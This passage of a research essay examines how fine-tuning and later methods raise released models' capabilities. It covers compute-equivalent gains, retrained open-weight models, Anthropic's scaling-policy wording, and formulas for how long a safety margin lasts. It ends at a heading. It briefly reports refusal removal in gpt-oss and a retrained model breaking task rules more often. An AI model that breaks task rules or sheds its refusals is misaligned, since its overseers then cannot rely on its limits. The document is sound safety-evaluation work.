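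One example can be enough when fine-tuning only has to select among abilities a model already has. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. A model that can give either reply needs only one example to learn which kind the trainer wants.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on several model families and on tasks from arithmetic to complex reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The measure also predicted that LoRA would do worse than full fine-tuning when the data held more information than LoRA's small matrices could store.

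A claim that relies on outsiders having small budgets is weak from the start if the ability is latent, because people with few resources may be able to bring it out. If outsiders have to teach the model the ability, they need more resources, and the amount is easier to predict.

Excess description length depends on the training method, so an ability that seems to need 7,500 bits with today's method might need far fewer with a later one. And if fine-tuning doesn't improve the model at all, the measure is close to zero, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the ability is missing or the method was wrong.

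### Do these results apply to skills a model lacks?

Most of the striking results come from mathematics, and many of them from Qwen models, whose developers pre-trained them on material that improves their mathematics. A fair objection is that cheap fine-tuning works on these models because of the expensive training that preceded it, and that it may do little for a skill the model lacks.

The experiments support much of this objection. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem, its MATH500 score rose only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Even for Qwen, a large part of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Training that encouraged varied output without checking any answers raised Qwen's score from 36.0% to 63.4%. The researchers attribute much of the gain from some examples to the model learning to present its answers properly, although the sail problem clearly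 improved the score beyond that.

The $7.20 runs support the same conclusion. DeepScaleR improved a lot, but a general Qwen model and a small Llama model did not improve on the AIME. Khan and colleagues suspect that the Llama model had too few successes for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

A small amount of training may also elicit less improvement in subjects that rely on memory. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that base models already score close to the best post-trained models on knowledge-heavy tests, but well below them on mathematics and instruction following. A low score is therefore better evidence of a missing capability on factual questions than on reasoning problems. Adding the missing facts takes far more data, as in the experiments that turned 265 texts into 455 million tokens.

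The objection is therefore right about what a few dollars can do, but it helps a developer only if the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous skill. That is hard to show for a general model trained on much of the internet. Many dangerous tasks also require planning, tool use and checking for errors as well as knowledge, and the model may already have some of these abilities. The biology gains in gpt-oss came mostly from ending refusals and using a browser, so they seem to reflect existing abilities more than new ones. Outsiders could probably get much of that gain for far less than the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed.

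## How much released models and their successors have gained from later methods

The best way to measure how long upper-bound claims stay valid would be to elicit a model's best performance on a test, then repeat the test on the same weights a year or two later with newer methods. None of the available studies does exactly this. Some compare different models, some compare a raw model with a finished product, and some use tests whose questions may have leaked. Together they still give a fair idea of how large the gains have been and which skills they affect.

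### Converting gains into pre-training compute

Ten extra points on an easy quiz may mean less than three on a hard one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to improve the score as much as the new method does. The calculation has four steps:

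1. Measure the score p of a model pre-trained with compute C, without the new method.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the method.
3. Estimate the pre-training compute C′ that a model without the method would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples involves a verifier, a second model that reads candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and picks the one most likely to be right. With a verifier trained only on whether final answers were correct, a small model scored 52%. A model with about 200 times the pre-training compute scored 72%. Training the verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step raised the small model's score by about 8 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, 200 times the compute adds 20 points, so a gain of 8 points is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. The extra training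 took roughly 0.001% of the pre-training compute, although people had to label 800,000 steps.

Davidson and colleagues made such estimates for more than a dozen methods, using results from other papers. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Some methods also made the model more expensive to run:

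| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Learning from a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
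| OpenAI's InstructGPT training | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

The largest figures are the least trustworthy, because they depend on how much the score would have improved with extra pre-training. If 200 times the compute had added only 2 points in the verifier example, the same 8-point improvement would have equalled a gain of 200^4, or 1.6 billion. This problem affects the actual estimate for fine-tuning on cleaned papers, which is a gain of 1,700 on one mathematics test, and 1.2 million if the model also takes the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They also warn that researchers may choose tests on which their own methods do well.

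Most of these estimates compare a method with no method, which gives a safety evaluator another reason for caution. A competent evaluator in 2023 already gave the model tools and worked examples, so only the further gain from a later method would have threatened the upper bound. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining methods brings diminishing returns, so the gains can't simply be multiplied together. The factor of 8 for the better verifier is more relevant than most of the larger figures because it compares a new method with a good earlier one.

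In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, o1's advantage over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pre-training compute. Estimates across several tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. In the Claude models that Epoch AI examined, roughly half of the gain came from longer reasoning when answering.

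This is closer to what an evaluator needs to know, since nobody outside a few companies could have used o1's training method when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But Epoch AI had to guess which closed models shared pre-training. For instance, it treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

Faster rates in the literature usually measure something other than gains to a released model. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixtyfold a year. The estimate compares new models with older ones, so it can include gains from better architectures and pre-training data, which outsiders cannot change in a released model. It is therefore better evidence of how soon somebody will build a better model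 than of how far an old one will improve.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published a more direct test. It gave versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 tasks covering programming, system administration, research questions and estimation. The models worked in a simple agent program with access to a computer.

The base model succeeded 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time in the same agent program, so OpenAI's post-training had raised the score sixfold. METR then tried to raise it further with improved prompts, more tools and a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose among eight actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the margin of error on both scores was 6 points and the improvement was not statistically significant.

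OpenAI's contribution of 25 points was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best agent. The figure is probably an overestimate, since METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and had chosen some of the tasks because a similar agent could sometimes solve them. Still, it shows that testing a raw base model with a few prompts badly understates how capable its owner can make it.

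The later 8 points are better evidence about ageing, because they show what a capable outside team could add to a model that its developer had already trained well, about nine months after that version came out. The result is compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of well over ten points. METR could only fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's online service, which offered supervised training but not reinforcement learning. Six months later, OpenAI's o1 preview showed how much large-scale reinforcement learning could add in mathematics and science.

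### The best results from thousands of open-weight models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026) has by far the most data. Its four researchers collected scores for about 5,000 post-trained models from a public leaderboard and tested more than 2,000 others themselves, with releases running from 2022 to March 2026. For each model they estimated the compute used to pre-train its base model. They then asked how well the best post-trained models do at each level of compute C, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the answer:

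q(C) = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log₁₀ C).

Here σ is the logistic function, y₀ is the curve's lowest value, and y₀ + L is its highest. The researchers require b to be zero or more, so extra compute never lowers the curve. They fit the curve to the 98th percentile, the score that 98 in 100 models do not exceed. To do this, they penalize a model one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model one point below it (0.98 against 0.02).

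The researchers sorted the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and tested it on models from the next. If the curve still holds, about 2% of the new models should score above it.

On four of the six tests, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of that. Of these, MMLU-Pro and GPQA depend heavily on knowledge, while BBH and MuSR test general reasoning. The curve was less stable on the hardest problems in the MATH competition set, where clearly more new models beat it than expected. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. For a base model pre-trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curves fitted to all periods together give 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard mathematics and 83% on IFEval.

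The stable results are encouraging for evaluators, but a curve at the 98th percentile leaves out the most successful 2% of models, or about 100 out of 5,000. Someone planning a training run can sensibly ignore them, since the best results may owe a lot to luck or leaked test questions. They matter more when an open-weight model is near a danger threshold, because publishing one unusually successful version is enough to give others the dangerous capability.

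### Why the curve for 13-billion-weight models moved so far

The same study contains much more dramatic figures when it groups models by size instead of compute. The researchers estimated the 98th-percentile score of a model with 13 billion weights at the start and the end of the period they covered:

| Test | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics (MATH level 5) | 3% | 94% |
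| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

This doesn't measure what better fine-tuning did for a 13-billion-weight model downloaded in 2022, because newer models of the same size may have been pre-trained with far more compute. Pre-training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in the training text. A 13-billion-weight model trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, and one trained on 18 trillion takes nine times as many. The newer model looks like a sudden improvement on a chart by size, where both models have the same horizontal position, but on a chart by compute it sits further to the right, where the curve was already higher. The boundary by size can therefore rise steeply while the boundary by compute hardly moves.

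Extra pre-training doesn't account for the whole rise in mathematics. Training a 13-billion-weight model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, and the curve by compute gives 54% for that amount, compared with the 94% above. Much of the difference is probably due to time, because the 54% pools all the leaderboard periods and the 94% describes the latest date. Better fine-tuning may have contributed, but so may better pre-training data, which can improve a new base model without any increase in compute.

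New base models also make the results by compute harder to interpret. The leaderboard data include hardly any models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family in the earliest period, but more than 200 by the last three months of 2024. Qwen2.5 is unusually good at mathematics, so it could have raised the curve even if nobody had found a better way to fine-tune older models.

The researchers partly separated these effects by dividing models released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025 according to whether their base-model families had already appeared on it. Nearly all the new results still fell below the early-2025 curves. The few clear exceptions were in hard mathematics and seem to have come from new base families. On this evidence, another year of fine-tuning did not raise the older families above the best results already known for their level of compute.

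That is some evidence that upper bounds can stay valid for a long time, but the early-2025 curve may already include the largest recent advance in mathematics, because DeepSeek had published R1 and its distilled models in January 2025. The curve also reflects the strongest model families at each level of compute. A weaker base model could gain 30 points from a new method and still end up below the curve, which would invalidate a developer's upper bound for that model without showing up in the study.

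### The same weights, trained again

The clearest evidence comes from different teams starting with identical public weights. Z.AI published GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion weights, in the summer of 2025, together with its own post-trained version, GLM-4.5-Air. Later that year the company Prime Intellect fine-tuned the same base model, as it describes in *INTELLECT-3* (2025). In September 2026, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, reported a third version, made at Amazon. They tested all three in the same way:

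| Test | GLM-4.5-Air (2025) | INTELLECT-3 (2025) | Rufus-Air (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 86.5% | 82.6% | 86.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 73.9% | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 59.6% | 70.1% | 76.4% |
| IFBench, following exact instructions | 33.6% | 29.3% | 76.9% |
| BrowseComp, difficult web searches | 22.7% | 12.3% | 37.1% |
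| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 50.6% | 46.0% | 65.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, working at a command line | 24.7% | 25.8% | 42.7% |

After about a year, outsiders had more than doubled one score, raised several others by 14 to 18 points, and barely changed the results in mathematics and science. The mathematics score was already nearly 90%, so it had little room to rise. On a creative-writing test, Rufus-Air did worse than Z.AI's own version.

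Much of the improvement came from better data. The supervised stage used 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. Other models, including gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, had written many of the examples, and some of the agent datasets did not appear until 2026. Before any reinforcement learning, the new model beat GLM-4.5-Air by 24 points on IFBench. Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on one type of task after another, including long tasks that use tools.

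The comparison is still an imperfect measure of ageing. Z.AI built GLM-4.5-Air for general use and presumably did not try to maximise its score on each of these tests. A determined evaluator in August 2025 might have closed much of the gap in following instructions. Chang and colleagues also tested agent skills in the same software environments they had used to train Rufus-Air. That familiarity probably helped the model and may account for some of the 18 points on Terminal-Bench.

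INTELLECT-3's measured lead over GLM-4.5-Air depended partly on the test setup. In Prime Intellect's own tests, its model beat GLM-4.5-Air by 6 points on the 2025 AIME, but the two were level when Chang and colleagues tested them. In programming, INTELLECT-3 led by 8 points in the original report and 10 in the later one. Prime Intellect trained the model for two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips, or about 740,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $1.5 million, which is in the range OpenAI assumed for an attacker's spending on gpt-oss.

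Teams working at nearly the same time can also get very different results from the same weights. In the summer of 2025, two outside groups released new versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published a year earlier. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) compares them, along with two of DeepSeek's own post-trained versions of DeepSeek-V3's base model:

| Test | Cogito 405B | Hermes 4 405B | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
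|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 32.7% | 78.1% | 42.2% | 83.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.9% | 61.4% | 49.2% | 71.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.6% | 80.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.4% | 25.8% | 18.6% | 22.0% |

Within each pair, mathematics scores differ by more than 40 points and knowledge test scores by less than 5. Training for long reasoning explains most of the gap between the DeepSeek models, since V3-0324 answers without a long chain of reasoning, but both Llama versions ran in reasoning mode.

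The spread between the Llama versions has little to do with the passage of time. If the Cogito team had been evaluating Llama for safety and had reported its mathematics result as an upper bound, another team would have exceeded that bound by 45 points within weeks. To measure how fast methods improve, an evaluator has to separate that improvement from ordinary differences in quality between attempts.

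### Does a heavily trained model have anything left to gain?

Most of these large gains came from training that started with a base model. A model that has already had extensive post-training may have little left to gain. OpenAI's researchers interpreted their small improvements on gpt-oss's cybersecurity tests this way. METR's 8-point gain and the small change in mathematics and science performance from GLM-4.5-Air to Rufus-Air are also consistent with this explanation.

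But METR and OpenAI could try only the methods available at the time, and both of their results concern multi-step work with tools, where methods have since improved. In November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen) reported a more recent test of the argument. Mehta and Chen took a 120-billion-weight model, about the size of gpt-oss-120b, that Nvidia had already post-trained. They gave it further reinforcement learning on five sets of tasks written by experts, one set at a time, using low-rank adaptation at rank 32.

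Scores rose on all twelve main tests, by between 4.5 and 13.8 points, though the gain on one programming test was within the margin of error. On another programming test, further training raised the model's score from 86.9% to 92.1%, removing about 40% of its remaining failures. On AutomationBench, a test of office work across several software services, the success rate nearly doubled, from 14.8% to 27.5%.

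Nvidia's original model often acted before it had found the necessary information. On 74% of the office tasks it never opened the inbox or the company chat, and training reduced that to 41%. The gpt-oss failures in cybersecurity had similar causes, such as poor use of tools and giving up too early. Both models were already heavily trained, so later training may well correct such habits in gpt-oss too.

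The improvement was uneven. The version with extra programming training gained 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench in the agent program it had trained with, but only a statistically insignificant 1.6 points in a different one. It did not improve on SWE-bench Verified. A version trained to read charts improved by 11 points with its usual tools and by almost nothing without them. These results suggest that the model partly learned to work with particular tools, which limits how widely the gain applies. But an attacker can choose the tools and train the model to use them.

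A version of the model trained only to answer questions about PDF documents gained 8 points on the office-work test, although it had never practised with the services used in that test. It also broke the rules of the tasks more often. The gain makes it more plausible that a company retraining a model for its own business might accidentally raise a dangerous ability, which METR was concerned about with gpt-oss.

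Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and four of the twelve tests, so an independent replication would be valuable. Small teams can already run this kind of experiment. *BenchEvolver* (2026) used the same rented training service and the same adapter rank to train OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b on programming problems.

The argument about limited headroom therefore seems right for factual knowledge and for tests on which a model already scores close to 100%. It is much less convincing for agent skills, and an evaluator shouldn't infer from a plateau in mathematics that agent skills have plateaued too.

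### Leaked questions and training for the test

Some of the apparent progress on public tests isn't real. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describes a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion weights, named "Benchmaxx", that scored 48% on hard mathematics, while the next best model from the same base scored 8%. The researchers didn't establish the cause, but other developers would normally adopt a method that worked this well.

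Some test questions get into public training data. Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 of their 9 million examples because they overlapped, or might have overlapped, with tests. Most of these came from one synthetic dataset with material resembling Terminal-Bench. One of their searches found 25 matches with the 2024 AIME but only one with the 2026 competition, which is a good reason to prefer new questions. Even careful searches can miss reworded questions.

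Some evidence also weighs against leakage as the main explanation for progress in mathematics. The capability-curve researchers compared 90 models' scores on the 2025 AIME with their scores on older problems. If the AIME questions had leaked, models released after the competition should have done better on it than their scores on the older problems predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

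Training aimed at a particular test can produce a real but narrow skill. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents fine-tune a small base model to excel at one named test, and they can check the score as they work. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which fine-tuned a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights in this way. Its versions averaged 36.5% over seven tests, compared with 44.8% for Qwen's official release. But on a test of calling software functions, GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 93.5% and the official release scored 84.0%.

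A safety evaluator shouldn't discount that result, although a researcher comparing general-purpose models would want to. An attacker also wants a model that is good at one thing, and may not care what happens to its other abilities. An official release with broad skills is therefore a poor guide to the highest score somebody could reach in one narrow field. However, a dangerous field may not have a ready-made test for the attacker to train against.

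### From benchmark scores to dangerous abilities

All the tests above cover harmless tasks, and most have answers that a program or another model can check, which favours recent training methods. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit from reasoning training on about a tenth of the tests it examined. A test of working out where a photograph was taken showed one of the smallest gains, and a creative-writing test also showed little gain. If a dangerous task depends on judgement that nobody can score quickly, progress on it may be slower than on the tests above.

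Improvement could also be faster on dangerous tasks. METR pointed out that developers have already put a lot of work into ordinary programming and office tasks. They have had less reason to train models for dangerous ones, so easy improvements may remain there.

The type of task probably matters more than the average gain. Results in competition mathematics are weak evidence of whether a model could help with laboratory work. Gains in using a command line, repairing software and persisting through long tasks are more relevant to cyberattacks, and Rufus-Air scored at least 15 points higher than Z.AI's version on two tests of such skills. But a rise from 25% to 43% on Terminal-Bench doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker. Measuring that would require comparing how people perform on the dangerous task, or a close proxy for it, with and without the retrained model.

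## Allowing for methods not yet invented: safety margins and the lifetime of a claim

An evaluator who expects outsiders to improve a model after release can allow for that in advance. Davidson and colleagues recommended that safety policies include a "safety buffer": restricting a model that is still below a dangerous level if projected improvements would raise it to that level.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60% on a hard mathematics test, and its own best fine-tuning run reaches 40%. The 20-point difference is the safety margin. The developer could claim that nobody with $1 million or less will get the model past 60% before December 2027. To justify that date, it needs a forecast of how quickly new methods will raise the score. In case the forecast is wrong, it could add that the claim ends sooner if anyone publishes a method that adds more than 10 points to a similar model's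 score.

### Anthropic's wording in 2025

The clearest published wording of this kind is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (effective May 2025). When a model needed full testing, Anthropic had to assess whether the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even if the model had not come close to it in any test.

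A method counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic also left a safety margin in case a customer modified a closed model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, or somebody stole the model in the months after testing and built a more dangerous one from it.

To judge how much headroom it needed, Anthropic informally forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve before the next full round of tests, and how the model would score on the same tasks when that round began. It described both as open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts enough to rely on them for judgments about risk. It also conceded that "estimating these future effects is very difficult given the state of research today".

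Anthropic's approach has two strengths. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the second forecast can be checked against the actual score from the next round of tests. But Anthropic didn't specify how large the headroom was or what probability "unlikely" meant, so its staff had to judge whether a model was "sufficiently" far below a threshold.

The safety margin also had to cover gains from methods that already existed. Anthropic promised at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals, which is much less than the reinforcement learning OpenAI used on gpt-oss. If an evaluator does only this minimum, outsiders can use up part of the margin with existing methods on the day of the test.

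### What "surprising advances" leaves uncovered

Anthropic did not define a surprising advance, and whether an advance is surprising depends on when the evaluator makes the forecast. In August 2024, an evaluator could fairly have called the gains that DeepSeek later got from reinforcement learning in R1 surprising, and treated them as an exception to the claim. By October, OpenAI had previewed o1, and it was reasonable to expect that outsiders would find a similar method, so a claim made then should have allowed for R1.

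A developer could reduce this ambiguity by stating in advance how large a gain it expects. It might say that it expects gains of up to 10 points within a year, and that any larger gain counts as surprising and ends the claim. Without such a number, the developer can call any advance that exceeds its bound a surprise.

The wording also leaves out methods that are not widely accessible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic for excluding them without explaining why. A well-funded group with its own unpublished method could raise the model's capabilities above the claimed upper bound.

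Techniques also become more accessible over time. One that needs custom infrastructure one year may be part of a rented training service the next. A leading developer can easily foresee some of these changes because it already uses the technique privately, so it shouldn't count the method's later publication as a surprising advance.

Anthropic considered thefts in the months after testing but did not specify how long a thief would then have to improve the stolen model. A developer that publishes its weights faces the same uncertainty from the day of release, so its safety margin has to cover the years in which people may use the model, not just the months until the next test.

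Anthropic released a substantially different version of the policy on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The 2025 wording therefore illustrates how to write such a claim but does not describe current policy.

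### How other companies allow for later methods

The review of safety frameworks scored twelve companies on how they factor later improvements into capability assessments. For full marks, a company had to document its method for including them, or give the size of its margin and justify it with forecasts based on past progress. It also had to consider that some models have more room to improve than others, since extra computing power at the time of use helps reasoning models more. The review gave these scores:

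| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 25% | Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| 10% | NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, xAI |

Microsoft received its 50% for promising to retest models as post-training improves, rather than for leaving a margin at the start. The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks (version 2.2 for Anthropic). A company may allow for later methods in practice without having promised to.

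Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation or more capable attackers. Meta scored somewhat higher because it acknowledged that money may become less of a barrier to misuse over time.

Perhaps no one could have earned full marks for the margin. SaferAI, the organisation behind the review, had also supported an attempt to make the kind of forecast the criterion requires, and the forecasters concluded that there was not enough data available.

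### An attempt to forecast the gains

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how quickly a fixed model improves as new methods appear. They counted fine-tuning, prompting, tools, software that organises a model's work, and ways of choosing among several answers. A method qualified if it cost no more than 10% of what the original training cost and made each use no more than 100 times as expensive.

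They took compute-equivalent gains from published papers, extending the list by Davidson and colleagues, and adjusted each one to an imagined average task. They gave each new method an exponent between 0 and 1 for how much it would add, because methods that do similar things overlap. For instance, they estimated a gain of 8 for an early web-browsing method. Adding a retrieval method with a gain of 2 and an exponent of 0.2 raised the total for tools only to 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9.

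They then sorted the five category totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and combined them:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

M represents how well different kinds of method combine. If M is 1, the gains multiply in full, and if it is 0, only the largest gain counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 and called the choice arbitrary. Combined with the dates the methods appeared, this value gave a total gain that grew about tenfold a year.

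The result depends heavily on M. The last category totals in their table are 169 for better data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for organising software and 16 for tools. With these totals, the formula gives a total gain of about 1,200 if M is 0.3, about 45,000 if it is 0.6 and about 2.4 million if it is 0.8. The yearly growth rate varies less, from about 4-fold when M is 0.3 to about 40-fold when it is 0.8.

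Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and they were frank about the reasons:

- Many of the inputs were quick guesses, and nobody had properly measured how well the methods combine.
- Researchers tend to publish results on the tasks where their method does best.
- Later methods often used more computing power, so part of the growth came from spending more.
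- They had probably missed some methods, which would make the estimate too low. They expected this to roughly cancel out the effect of higher spending.
- A fixed model should eventually yield diminishing returns, but their data came from different models and could hide this. They thought it practically impossible for any later method to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

The estimate also predates the large gains from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so it missed the most important advance of the following year.

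Lifland and colleagues recommended running the methods together on the same base models, and tentatively advised forecasting raw scores instead of compute-equivalent gains. Raw scores are easier for an evaluator to use. Several agent scores for GLM-4.5-Air's base model rose by about 15 points between 2025 and 2026. If a developer expected the same pace for its own model, a 20-point margin would last about 16 months.

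### How long a margin lasts if progress is steady

The figures in this calculation and the next are illustrative. Let m be the safety margin, expressed as the compute-equivalent gain that would take the model from the evaluator's best result to the threshold. If new methods multiply the total gain by g each year, they have multiplied it by g^t after t years. They use up the margin when g^t = m, so

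lifetime in years = ln(m) / ln(g).

A tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years if methods improve twofold a year and 1.4 years if they improve fivefold:

| Safety margin | Twofold a year | Fivefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |

Raising the margin from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the claim's lifetime. An open-weight model that people may use for five years would need a 32-fold margin at the slowest of these rates and a 3,125-fold margin at the middle one. A developer could claim a 3,125-fold margin only for a model that is far from the threshold.

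Published estimates of software progress are of a similar size. A LessWrong post, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, finds that the computing power needed for a given performance usually falls by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year on knowledge tests, and by more than 10 in mathematics and programming. Its overall best guess is a factor of 6.3 a year. These figures include better pre-training, so the average rate for a released model is probably lower. That is less reassuring for skills that respond strongly to fine-tuning, such as mathematics.

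The rate also depends on the skill and the size of the model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that the capability curves were least stable on hard mathematics, where the limit rose mainly for models with a lot of pre-training compute and there was little sign of a general rise among smaller ones. A single margin for every skill and model size would therefore be too large in some cases and too small in others.

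### How long it lasts if progress comes in jumps

A bound can also fail all at once. Suppose that advances large enough to break it arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that none has arrived after t years is e^(−λt). If the developer accepts a probability ε that the claim is false by the end of its term, the longest term it can give is

−ln(1 − ε) / λ.

If such advances come once every five years on average (0.2 a year), the chance that the claim has failed reaches the 5% tolerance after 0.051/0.2 = 0.26 years, or about three months. It is 18% after one year and 63% after five. To keep the risk to 5% over five years, the developer would have to believe that such an advance comes only about once a century.

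This is much shorter than the lifetimes under steady progress because the developer now wants to be 95% sure, and rare events can happen early. With a tolerance of 20%, the lifetime would be 13 months at the same rate.

A bigger margin still helps, since fewer advances are large enough to overcome it. If doubling the margin halved the rate of dangerous advances, it would double the permitted term. But steady progress uses up the margin, so the risk grows with time as smaller jumps become enough to break the bound.

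The right rate is hard to estimate. A developer that counts reinforcement learning with checkable answers as the only sufficiently large jump in the past five years would estimate 0.2 jumps a year, but a single event is compatible with anything from about 0.005 to 1.1 a year at the usual 95% confidence level. With a 5% tolerance, the permitted term could be anywhere from 17 days to ten years. The three-month figure shows how demanding a 5% tolerance is, but it isn't a measurement of how long real claims last.

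### Adding the developer's lead

If a developer tests with methods that outsiders don't yet have, its claim stays valid longer. Suppose public methods reach the developer's level nine months after the evaluation date. They start to use up the margin only then, so under steady progress a tenfold margin lasts about 2.2 years instead of 1.4 at the fivefold rate, and about 4.1 years instead of 3.3 at the twofold rate. If the developer's methods trail the public ones, the delay is negative and shortens the margin's lifetime.

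When advances are sudden, the benefit depends on who makes them first. If the developer always does and the public follows nine months later, the three-month term becomes twelve months. If the public follows after four months, the time between the o1 preview and R1, the term becomes seven months. But if an outside group discovers and publishes the new method first, the term stays at three months.

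### When AI systems do the research

Most of the measured rates come from years when people did nearly all the research. According to Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, forecasts of what would happen once AI systems fully automate research at an AI company commonly estimate how much faster methods would improve than in those years. The same adjustment works for a safety margin. If methods improve k times as fast, the claim's lifetime under steady progress is divided by k.

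Anthropic now treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as one sign that a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Doubling means making two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. In Anthropic's worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective scale grows 9-fold a year. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold a year.

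Someone with a fixed set of weights would benefit only from algorithmic progress that concerns post-training. Even if all algorithmic progress did, a tenfold margin would last 2.1 years at a threefold gain per year, and just over one year if progress were twice as fast.

The margin could become too short well before research reached that threshold. Anthropic measures a doubling against the fastest pace it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. If AI systems made research one and a half times as fast, they would not cross the threshold, but every lifetime in the table above would be a third shorter.

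The direct evidence from 2026 is mixed. The *TrainExplorer* experiments showed that an AI agent can already fine-tune a small base model without human help. That makes existing methods easier to use, which is different from inventing new ones. The capability curves showed no general jump on most tests, but their data end in March 2026 and exclude what AI systems have contributed since.

More automation does not bring a proportional increase in progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasting models that divide AI research into many tasks and account for both the share of tasks AI can do and the computing power for experiments. If researchers lack computing power, ideas produced faster may just wait to be tested. Anthropic likewise notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

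This limit is probably weaker for fine-tuning than for pre-training. When a useful experiment costs $7 or $100, an AI system can run thousands for less than the price of one large training run. Progress in post-training methods may therefore speed up more than AI progress as a whole, and a developer relying on past rates could underestimate it.

Evaluators can use the same AI systems. A developer with more computing power than its likely attackers could have AI agents try thousands of training plans before release, which would leave fewer easy gains for others to find.

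For now, it seems sensible to calculate the lifetime at the past rate and again at twice that rate, then use the shorter result. Doubling the rate is a cautious judgment, because nobody has measured how much AI systems have accelerated post-training research.

### Can any margin cover an unknown kind of method?

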